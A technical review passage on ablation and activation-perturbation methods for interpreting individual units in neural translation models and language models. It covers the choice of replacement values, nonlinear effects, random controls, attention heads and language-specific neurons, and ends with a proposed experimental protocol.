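Part of a unit's measured effect comes from the replacement value rather than from the missing information. Li and Janson call this distortion spoofing, and comparing different replacement constants shows how large it can be.

In the image classifiers of *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, setting units to their mean did more damage than setting them to zero. The units in these networks pass through a function that turns negative numbers into zero, so zero can be a more typical value for them than the mean. For example, if a unit is 0 for 90% of images and 5 for the rest, its mean is 0.5. Setting it to zero changes its value for only 10% of images, while setting it to 0.5 changes its value for every image, to one it never normally takes.

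Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, propose a third replacement constant, the unit's most common value. They find it by sorting activations into narrow bins and taking the fullest bin. They reason that a unit has a resting value when the input contains nothing it responds to, and that damage grows as the replacement moves away from that value. Most of the attention units they examined have values spread evenly around zero, so zero, the mean and the most common value nearly coincide. A minority do not, including one unit in RoBERTa, a model that fills in missing words, whose values have two peaks, neither at zero. If a unit is near −1 for half of all words and near 3 for the other half, its mean is about 1, a value it may never take.

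They tested the alternatives by replacing randomly chosen attention units, 10% more at a time, in two models that continue text (OPT and Mistral), RoBERTa, and ViT, which classifies images. With half the units replaced, three of the models predicted correctly this often:

| Replacement | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa Large | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.1% | 73.0% | 80.3% |
| Most common value | 51.3% | 52.6% | 47.7% |
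| Mean | 49.7% | 51.1% | 48.7% |
| Zero | 48.0% | 48.7% | 48.7% |
| Value on random characters or pixels | 27.0% | 18.6% | 39.3% |
| Value on random tokens | 26.1% | 24.8% | – |
| Value on generated text | 17.9% | 16.1% | – |

Setting units to zero lowered Mistral's score by 12.0 percentage points, while setting them to their most common value lowered it by 8.7. So at least 3.3 of the 12.0 points, more than a quarter, came from the choice of zero. In ViT, the three constants did equally well within the margin of error, and which units the researchers happened to pick mattered more than which constant they used.

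No constant was best throughout. With 90% of RoBERTa's units replaced, zero gave 11.2% and the most common value only 6.4%.

Values from other inputs did by far the most damage at 50%, even though the units really produced them. But those inputs were random characters and tokens rather than ordinary text, so the units' activations on them may have been unusual. These values also carry much more false information about the input than a constant does. The result is therefore stronger evidence against using values from unusual inputs than against using those from ordinary sentences. It also comes from large random groups of units, and the error for a single unit could be much larger or smaller.

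Some units have no neutral value. For Dalvi and colleagues' position unit, zero and the mean both represent the middle of the sentence, and a value taken from a random word represents a random position. None of these values represents "no information about position", so a researcher can only say which false position the perturbation supplied.

Plotting a histogram of a unit's activations helps in choosing what value to set the unit to. If the ranking of units is the same for two or three values within the histogram's range, the choice probably doesn't matter. If the ranking changes, the researcher has to report it separately for each value.

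### Effects that change with the value

Even among natural values, a unit's effect needn't be proportional to the size of the change. Suppose that adding $\delta$ to a unit changes the logit of the correct word by $4\delta - \delta^2$:

| Added to the unit | Change in logit | Prediction from the slope at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | +4 |
| 2 | +4 | +8 |
| 4 | 0 | +16 |
| 5 | −5 | +20 |

A researcher would conclude that the unit has no effect if they tested only 4, and that it is harmful if they tested only 5.

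Ernst and colleagues plotted such curves for Llama 3.2 3B translating English words into French ("loved" to "aimé"). They first measured how much each unit's mean activation differed between prompts with ten solved examples and prompts with none. They multiplied this difference by a modified gradient to predict the effect of each of the model's 86,016 attention units. They then sampled units from the 16 with the highest predicted effects. In prompts without examples, they added different multiples of the difference to each sampled unit's activation and measured the logit of the correct French word.

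All of these units should have raised the logit, but some lowered it, and others made it rise and fall unevenly as the change grew. Changing two units in different layers together produced the highest logit when the two changes had different strengths. Applying the same strength to every unit would miss this combination.

They then built a search that repeatedly adjusts which units to change and the strength for each one. On twelve tasks in three models, changing 64 units this way gave average accuracies of 86% to 98% for prompts without examples. Changing the 64 units with the highest initial predictions, all at the same strength, gave 53% to 74%. The search improves both the choice of units and their strengths, so the gap can't be attributed to ignoring curved effects alone. It does show that first estimates miss a lot of the achievable accuracy, even with a good gradient.

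When Bau and colleagues changed the unit for grammatical number at "parties", only one of the values in their example gave a correct singular, so a test at another value would have suggested a different role for the unit.

A curve can also reveal a duplicate unit. In the $\min(3, h_1 + h_2)$ layer, the output stays at 3 when the first unit is at zero or above, but falls to 2 when the unit is at −1. The bend shows that the output depends on this unit, though that matters in practice only if the unit goes below zero on real sentences.

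So it is better to measure the effect at several values, such as the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the unit's activations, than at one. Any values outside this range, such as the −20 that changed a French verb, belong on the same plot with the natural range marked. Averaging over many sentences can hide how the output responds in each one. If the tense flips abruptly at a different value in each sentence, such as 0.1 in one and 0.3 in another, the average is a smooth slope.

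### Chance among many units

A unit's measured effect is exact for a given set of sentences, but it would differ somewhat on another set. Suppose this variation has a standard deviation of 0.2 BLEU and none of the 500 units in a layer has any real effect on average. If the errors are independent, the largest of the 500 measured losses will still be about 0.6 BLEU, so a researcher who reports only that unit will seem to have found a real effect.

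The same bias inflates real effects. The top-ranked unit usually ranks first partly because it affects the translation and partly because its effect happened to be unusually large on the test sentences.

Choosing units on one set of sentences and measuring their effects on another corrects this problem. The real part of the effect carries over, and the part due to chance averages out to zero. Ernst and colleagues did this by splitting the words of each task in half.

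Testing on held-out sentences doesn't show whether the chosen units are special, because changing any other units might do similar damage. Checking this requires a control group of random units. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2026) is a good example. They trained small 12-layer language models, each on English and one of 15 other languages, to study how the first language affects grammar in the second. They tested the models on BLiMP, a set of 67,000 pairs of English sentences in 67 categories. Each pair has one grammatical and one ungrammatical sentence, and a model is right if it gives the grammatical one a higher probability.

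For each category, they looked for units whose activations were larger in magnitude at the end of grammatical sentences than at the end of ungrammatical ones. They set the top 5% in each part of the network, 3,223 units in all, to zero, and accuracy fell by about 3%. Zeroing the same number of random units, over five random draws, lowered it by less than 1%.

They repeated the test on another kind of unit, the coordinates of each layer's output. Zeroing the selected coordinates lowered accuracy too, but zeroing random ones lowered it by almost the same amount. Without this random control, the drop from zeroing the selected coordinates would have looked like evidence that they encode grammar.

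When a translation into the other language came before the English sentence, zeroing the selected output coordinates caused a larger drop, of nearly 5%. Issam and colleagues attribute this to a lack of self-repair. The translation shifts the grammar units into the last layers, so the network has no further layers in which to recover from a perturbation. That is plausible, but they didn't measure compensation, and a change close to the output may do more damage for other reasons. Zeroing random coordinates also did more damage in this condition.

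Two features of the design leave some room for doubt. Selecting the top 5% always yields 3,223 units, even in a network where no unit responds to grammar. The study also describes choosing and testing the units on BLiMP, and its main text doesn't mention using separate sentences for the test. The resulting bias is probably small, because the study chose units by their activations rather than by the damage from zeroing them, and each category has 1,000 pairs. But the random units can't correct for this bias, because they weren't chosen using those sentences.

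A control is also less informative when it uses few random draws. If the chosen units are no different from random ones, they will still do more damage than each of five random sets one time in six. With 99 random sets, that happens one time in a hundred. Issam and colleagues averaged over 15 languages and 67 categories, which makes their result much firmer than a single comparison.

A control is stricter when its units resemble the chosen ones. Random units should come from the same layer and vary about as much as the chosen units, because zeroing a unit with large activations changes the hidden state more. Issam and colleagues also used a control group of units that had passed a similar selection. Some units passed with and without the preceding translation. Zeroing these did more than twice as much damage as zeroing an equal number that passed only with the translation. Both groups respond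 to grammar, so a general difference between grammar units and others can't explain the gap.

### A protocol

For a translation model with 500 units in the encoder's top layer, a researcher could combine these remedies as follows:

1. Divide the sentences into two halves, and decide on the outcomes before perturbing anything. The log-probability of a fixed reference is suitable for ranking units, and a count of one property, such as verbs in the past tense, for the final test.
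2. On the first half, record each unit's activations. Set each unit in turn to its 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles, which takes 1,500 runs, and keep the 20 units with the largest effects in either direction.
3. Still on the first half, group units whose activations are strongly correlated and perturb each group together. Keep any group with a large joint effect, because duplicates will have failed the previous step.
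4. On the second half, measure the 20 units again at nine values across their natural range. Do the same for 99 random units that vary about as much. This takes 1,071 runs and gives each chosen unit a curve and a range of effects to compare it with.
5. Perturb the 20 units in all 190 pairs and calculate the interactions. For the groups from step 3, erase the members in several random orders and average the drops.
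6. Repeat the largest effects with the attention weights held at their ordinary values, to see how much the decoder compensates or adds to the damage.
7. Break the results down by tense, number, gender and sentence length, so that gains in one kind of sentence can't hide losses in another.

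## Does the method work on Transformers and language models that translate?

A researcher can overwrite one number inside a Transformer as easily as inside an LSTM, but a Transformer has far more numbers that could count as units, and they are of several kinds. Most causal studies of translation in Transformers have perturbed larger components or directions that combine multiple units, so there is little direct evidence about single units.

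### What counts as a unit

At each word, a Transformer keeps a running vector called the residual stream, and every layer adds its output to it. A feed-forward layer reads this vector, $x$, and computes

$$a = f(xW_1), \qquad \text{output} = aW_2 = \sum_j a_j w_j$$

The matrix $W_1$ expands the vector, the nonlinear function $f$ acts on each number separately, and the matrix $W_2$ maps the result back to the original size. The vector $w_j$ is row $j$ of $W_2$. *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms* (2026) uses the common definition, in which $a_j$ is the activation of unit $j$.

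Zeroing such a unit subtracts $a_j w_j$ from the sum, which changes many coordinates of the residual stream at once, always along the direction of $w_j$. If $a_j$ is 2 and $w_j$ is (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0), the first two coordinates drop by 1.2 and 1.6.

A researcher could instead zero one coordinate of the residual stream, which deletes everything that all earlier layers have added to it. These coordinates are a less natural target because they are largely arbitrary. Layers apply weight matrices to the stream, so one could rotate the stream, rotate the matrices to match, and get the same translations from different coordinates (with a small adjustment to the normalization steps). Rotating the inner units would change the output, because $f$ acts on each one separately. Consistent with this argument, Issam and colleagues found that zeroing the output coordinates they had selected for grammar did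 hardly more damage than zeroing random ones.

Many current language models use a gated feed-forward layer, in which each inner unit is a product $a_j u_j$. The gate $a_j$ is the output of the nonlinear function, and $u_j$ is a plain weighted sum. Setting the gate to zero also sets the product to zero, so it doesn't matter which of the two is zeroed. It does matter which is replaced with its mean. Changing a gate from 0.5 to its mean of 0.1 shrinks the unit's contribution to a fifth but lets it still vary with $u_j$, whereas replacing the product with its mean makes the contribution constant.

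Perturbing every unit takes much longer in a Transformer than in an LSTM layer. The base Transformer of Vaswani and colleagues has 24,576 inner units across its encoder and decoder, and the language model Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752, with 14,336 in each of its 32 layers. If translating a test set takes one minute, perturbing each unit once takes about 8 hours for a 500-unit LSTM layer, 17 days for the base Transformer and 319 days for Llama. Researchers therefore usually rank units with a gradient estimate and perturb only the top ones.

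Real effects are also harder to distinguish from chance when there are more units. With the same random variation as in the earlier example, the largest loss due to chance rises from about 0.6 BLEU among 500 units to about 0.9 among 458,752, while the real effect of a single unit is probably smaller.

### Multilingual translation models

Some work on encoder-decoder Transformers has zeroed individual units, but as part of training. Xie, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Importance-based Neuron Allocation for Multilingual Neural Machine Translation*, wanted one model to translate between several languages without blurring the differences between them. They first trained an ordinary multilingual model and estimated how much each unit $i$ matters for each language pair $m$:

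$$\Theta^m(i) = \text{average of } \left| \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_i} h_i \right|$$

$L$ is the model's loss, and the product uses the gradient to estimate how zeroing the unit would change that loss. They kept the top 90% of units in each part of the network on for every language pair. Each remaining unit stayed on only for pairs where its importance exceeded 70% of its maximum across all pairs. For example, a unit with an importance of 1.0 for Italian to English, 0.8 for Romanian to English and 0.3 for Dutch to English would stay on for the first two pairs and be set to zero for the third. They then trained the model further with these units off for the relevant pairs, and kept them off when it translated.

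| Average BLEU | 8 directions among 4 languages | English to 12 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary multilingual model | 28.87 | 36.26 |
| Units assigned by gradient estimate | 30.12 | 36.58 |
| Units assigned by average size of activation | 29.89 | 36.66 |

Switching units off and training further was followed by gains of 1.25 and 0.32 BLEU. These gains can't be compared with the drop of 15 to 20 points that Bau and colleagues found when they erased 50 units from a finished model, because further training lets the remaining units adapt. Some of the gain may come from the further training itself, since the main comparison doesn't include a model trained further with every unit on.

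Assigning units by the size of their activations, with no estimate of their effect, worked about as well (last row of the table), so the results don't show that the gradient estimate found the units each language needs. Xie and colleagues argue that the estimate is nearly exact because the network's nonlinear function consists of straight segments. But the loss also depends on the curved function that turns logits into probabilities, and that curve made the estimate too small in the two-word example.

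Similarly, *Neuron Specialization* (2024) identifies specialized units in the feed-forward layers of a multilingual translation model, then continues training with the layers divided by task. This is also a way to build a better model, and it doesn't isolate the effect of any one unit on a translation.

The most direct measurements of how a small ablation affects BLEU come from attention heads. A Transformer's attention layer has several heads, each of which computes its own attention weights and uses them to mix information from other words. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) zeroed the 96 heads of a translation model's encoder one at a time. The intact model scored 36.05 BLEU. Only eight of the removals changed the score by a statistically significant amount, and four of those eight raised it.

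If none of the 96 heads mattered, about five would still pass a 5% significance threshold by chance, and about one would pass at 1%. The number of encoder heads with a real individual effect could therefore be even smaller. The researchers conclude that most heads are redundant given the rest of the model, and ablating one component at a time finds little when components are redundant. Each head outputs dozens of numbers at each word, so if removing a whole head leaves BLEU unchanged, removing a single unit is unlikely to change it.

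### Attention heads in language models

A language model reads the source sentence as part of a prompt and continues the text with a translation, without a separate encoder. In *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) perturbed attention heads and whole feed-forward layers in LLaMA2-7B while it translated single words. They used path patching, copying activations from a second prompt that didn't ask for a translation. In one pair, both prompts gave the English word "cloud", followed by the Chinese name for the Chinese language in the first prompt and by the word "Nothing" in the second.

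Fewer than 5% of the heads changed the logit of the correct word by more than 1%. Most of these heads were in layers 12 to 20 or in the last two layers. Language pairs with a language in common shared over 60% of these heads. Replacing the heads' outputs with their averages greatly reduced the accuracy of English-to-Chinese translation, while doing the same to random heads changed it by less than 2%. Among the feed-forward layers, the first 15 had almost no effect, and the last one changed the correct word's logit by 70%.

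The word "cloud" is the same in both prompts, so this contrast mainly finds components that respond to the request for Chinese. Heads that carry the meaning of "cloud" may have similar outputs in both runs, in which case swapping them would have no effect.

In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) separated these two functions for whole sentences, in 20 directions between English and ten other languages. Their prompts contained five example translations and no instruction. They corrupted the prompts either by putting the example translations into a mixture of wrong languages or by replacing them with unrelated sentences in the right language. Then they copied each head's average output on intact prompts into the corrupted run and measured how far this restored the probability of the correct next word. They call a head a "language head" if it helps after the first corruption,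 and a "translation head" if it helps after the second.

The two groups are mostly separate. The top 5% of each had an overlap of 0.13 (the shared heads divided by all the heads in either group), so about 23% of the heads on each list are also on the other, compared with 5% if the lists were random.

They then asked Gemma-3-12B for translations with an ordinary instruction and set the top 1% of language heads to zero. When translating from English, the model no longer kept to the target language and mixed several languages within a sentence. When translating into English, it still wrote English, and quality declined more gradually. Zeroing the translation heads instead reduced quality gradually from English and drastically into English. Zeroing random heads did less damage in both directions. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that writing English is the model's default after training mostly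 on English, so it needs the language heads only to override that default.

BLEU alone would not distinguish these failures. A perfect Spanish translation scores close to zero if the reference is French, so Lasnier and colleagues also counted how often the output was in the right language. A study of single units would need the same check.

They also looked for the heads that Zhang and colleagues had found in the same model, LLaMA2-7B. Four of the top five were language heads, as expected from the "Nothing" prompts. But the head that Zhang and colleagues ranked first had an effect close to zero. So a component with the largest effect in one set of prompts can have almost no effect in another, and single units are unlikely to be more stable.

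### Does the damage concern translation?

*The Interlingua Hypothesis* (Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes that language models translate by converting the source sentence into a language-independent representation and then writing the target sentence from it. If so, the components that matter for translation should also matter for tasks in a single language.

One study tested Llama-3.1-8B and Aya-23-8B on all 56 translation directions between eight languages. For each attention head, it used gradients to estimate how much the head raises or lowers the probability of a correct translation when the prompt contains the matching source sentence instead of an unrelated one. The most influential heads were largely the same across directions, and the effect of each had the same sign in almost all of them.

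For each target language, they then took the ten heads that most favoured correct translations and replaced each head's output with its average. BLEU fell in all eight languages, by about twice as much as when they replaced random heads from the same layers. Replacing the same ten heads also weakened the models' preference for correct answers to multiple-choice questions in a single language, again more than replacing random heads did. The effect on a grammar test was smaller.

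Their other results support the same conclusion. A model with one number for each source language and one for each target language accounts for 93% of the variation in Llama's BLEU scores and 88% in Aya's, which leaves little variation that could be specific to a language pair. Training Llama on mostly Xhosa text with no translations raised its Xhosa-to-English score from 16.84 to 24.81, while training on translations raised it to 24.88. In a smaller model, the text without translations produced 73% of the gain.

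A drop in BLEU after an ablation or other perturbation doesn't show that the component has a special role in translation, because the perturbation may damage the model's use of language in general. Repeating the perturbation on a task that involves no translation controls for this.

A mixed direction may be more specific to translation than a whole head. In *Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors*, Laiyk, Gallego and colleagues (2026) studied three models of 2 to 3 billion parameters. They added up the average outputs of the most important heads on English-to-French word pairs to get a single vector, and did the same for English to German and English to Spanish. Adding such a vector to the residual stream moved the correct translation up the model's ranking of next words in all ten target languages tested. For "password", the words that gained most included Spanish "contraseña"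 and Russian "пароль".

Projecting the direction out lowered the ranking of correct translations, including in languages not used to build the vector. Accuracy on general tests changed by at most 1 to 2 points. This looks more selective than ablating the ten heads of Brinton and colleagues, perhaps because a head's output also contains information unrelated to translation. But the studies used different measures. Brinton and colleagues measured how strongly the model favored the right answer, which can weaken without changing any answer. The ranking used by Laiyk and colleagues is also a lenient measure, because a word that rises from 10,000th place to 5,000th still won't appear in the output.

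These studies show very little about single units. A head in LLaMA2-7B outputs 128 numbers at each word, and the effect of removing it could come from one of them or from all of them. The coordinates inside a head are also arbitrary, like those of the residual stream, because no nonlinear function acts on them individually. The feed-forward layer that changed the logit by 70% has 11,008 units, and the experiment doesn't show whether the change came from a few important units or thousands of minor ones.

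### Units for particular languages

Researchers have perturbed feed-forward units to find out which ones respond to a particular language. The usual method records how often each unit is positive in each language, rescales these rates so that they sum to 1, and calculates their entropy:

$$\text{entropy}_j = -\sum_k r_j^k \log r_j^k$$

Here $r_j^k$ is the rescaled rate of unit $j$ in language $k$. The entropy is low if the unit is active mainly in one language. With seven languages, a unit that is positive equally often in all of them has an entropy of 1.95. A unit that is positive on 80% of French words and 2% of the words in each other language has an entropy of 0.62.

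This method ignores the size of the activations and treats all negative values alike. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead compares the full distribution of a unit's activations in each language. It selects a unit for French if the French distribution hardly overlaps with any of the others. In the models studied, 63% to 72% of the English units selected this way have a negative average activation on English text, so a method that counts positive values can't find them.

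For such units, zero is a poor replacement value. Suppose a unit averages −0.05 in French and −0.25 in other languages. Setting it to zero moves it further from the other languages, which makes it look more French. The researchers therefore replaced each unit's activation with its mean over the other languages, here −0.25. They also checked that the older method did no worse with this replacement than with zeroing.

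Researchers found 2,972 units in Llama-3.1-8B that were each specific to one of seven languages, about 0.65% of its feed-forward units. Replacing the units for one language raised the model's average prediction error (the negative log-probability of each word) in that language by 1.198, which cuts the probability of a typical correct word to about 30% of what it was. The error in other languages rose by only 0.006.

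They also moved random units in the same layers by the same number of standard deviations. This raised the error by 0.013 in both the target language and the others, about 1% of the main effect, so the distance moved can't explain the damage.

Chinese was an exception. Replacing its few single-language units raised the error by only 0.01 on one set of texts, because most units that respond to Chinese also respond to Japanese. Replacing 232 units shared by the two languages raised the error on the same texts by 1.24 in Chinese and 0.92 in Japanese.

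**Switching the language.** The researchers then tried to switch the output into English by setting the English units to their average activation on English text, and out of English by setting them to their average activation on other languages. The table gives the share of outputs in the intended language.

| English units changed | Into English | Out of English |
|---|---|---|
| 61 units from the older method | 97% | 1% |
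| 68 units with a positive average | 96% | 15% |
| All units with a negative average | 71% | 75% |
| The top 68 of these | 43% | 76% |

So different units are effective for switching into English and for switching out of it, and the older method finds only those for switching into English. But the experiment doesn't measure how well the model translates, because the score comes from software that only identifies the language of a text. A fluent French sentence about the wrong subject would count as a success.

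*Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) raised the activations of units specific to the target language while small models translated from English, and measured the effect in BLEU. The prompts didn't name the target language. In SeaLLMs3-1.5B, the score rose from 1.43 to 18.49 for French and from 1.47 to 15.57 for Portuguese, but fell from 1.01 to 0.12 for Haitian Creole and from 0.93 to 0.24 for Quechua.

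A score of 1.43 is about what a model would get for writing in the wrong language, so most of the large gain probably comes from writing French at all. Testing whether the units also improve the translation would require naming the target language in the prompt and comparing only the outputs that are in French both with and without the change.

Language-specific units affect more than the choice of language. Replacing the units for one language, out of the 2,972, lowered Llama's accuracy on reading questions in that language by 4.9 percentage points on average and didn't change its accuracy in the others. The intact model answers 47% correctly and would get 25% by guessing, so it lost about a fifth of its advantage over chance. All these results come from groups of dozens or hundreds of units, so none shows what one unit does by itself.

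### A hundred units for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues found groups of 100 to 200 inner units for English subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. These groups were about as small as groups of sparse autoencoder directions with the same effect. The result showed that many researchers had given up on units in language models too early. They had trained sparse autoencoders to find better directions because they thought superposition spread each property over too many units.

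They used four sentence patterns, such as "The secretaries near the cars" followed by "have" or "has". They ranked units on 300 pairs of sentences and tested them on 40 others. The outcome, $m$, is the logit difference between the two verb forms. To test a group $C$, they set all the other feed-forward units to their means and calculated

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

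where $m(M)$ is the value in the intact model and $m(\varnothing)$ the value with every unit at its mean. If these are 4.0 and 0, and the group alone gives 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. They also ran the opposite test, with the group at its means and all the other units intact. With about 200 units in the group, the others produced almost none of the difference. This rules out a large reserve of duplicates elsewhere in the feed-forward layers, and shows that self-repair did not make up for the loss.

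In one experiment, the researchers asked 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" and multiplied the activation of a single unit in layer 23 by factors between 0 and 2. For most of the questions, some factor changed the model's top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". These changes to the activation are modest compared with the −20 that changed a French verb in the LSTM, so they are better evidence of what the unit does in ordinary use.

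None of this involved translation. The agreement test uses short English templates and a choice between two forms of one verb, while a translation model has to read tense or number in one language and express it in another. The test also left intact the attention layers, which translation depends on heavily. A hundred units is also far more than the single unit this method perturbs. If all of them contributed equally, zeroing one would remove only about 1% of the signal.

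The same procedure would work for tense in translation. A researcher could ask Llama to translate "The committee supported the efforts" and "The committee supports the efforts" into Spanish. They could then measure the logit difference between "apoyó" and "apoya" and find the smallest group of units that controls it. Repeating this with other verbs and target languages would show whether the units represent tense in general or only the endings of particular Spanish verbs.
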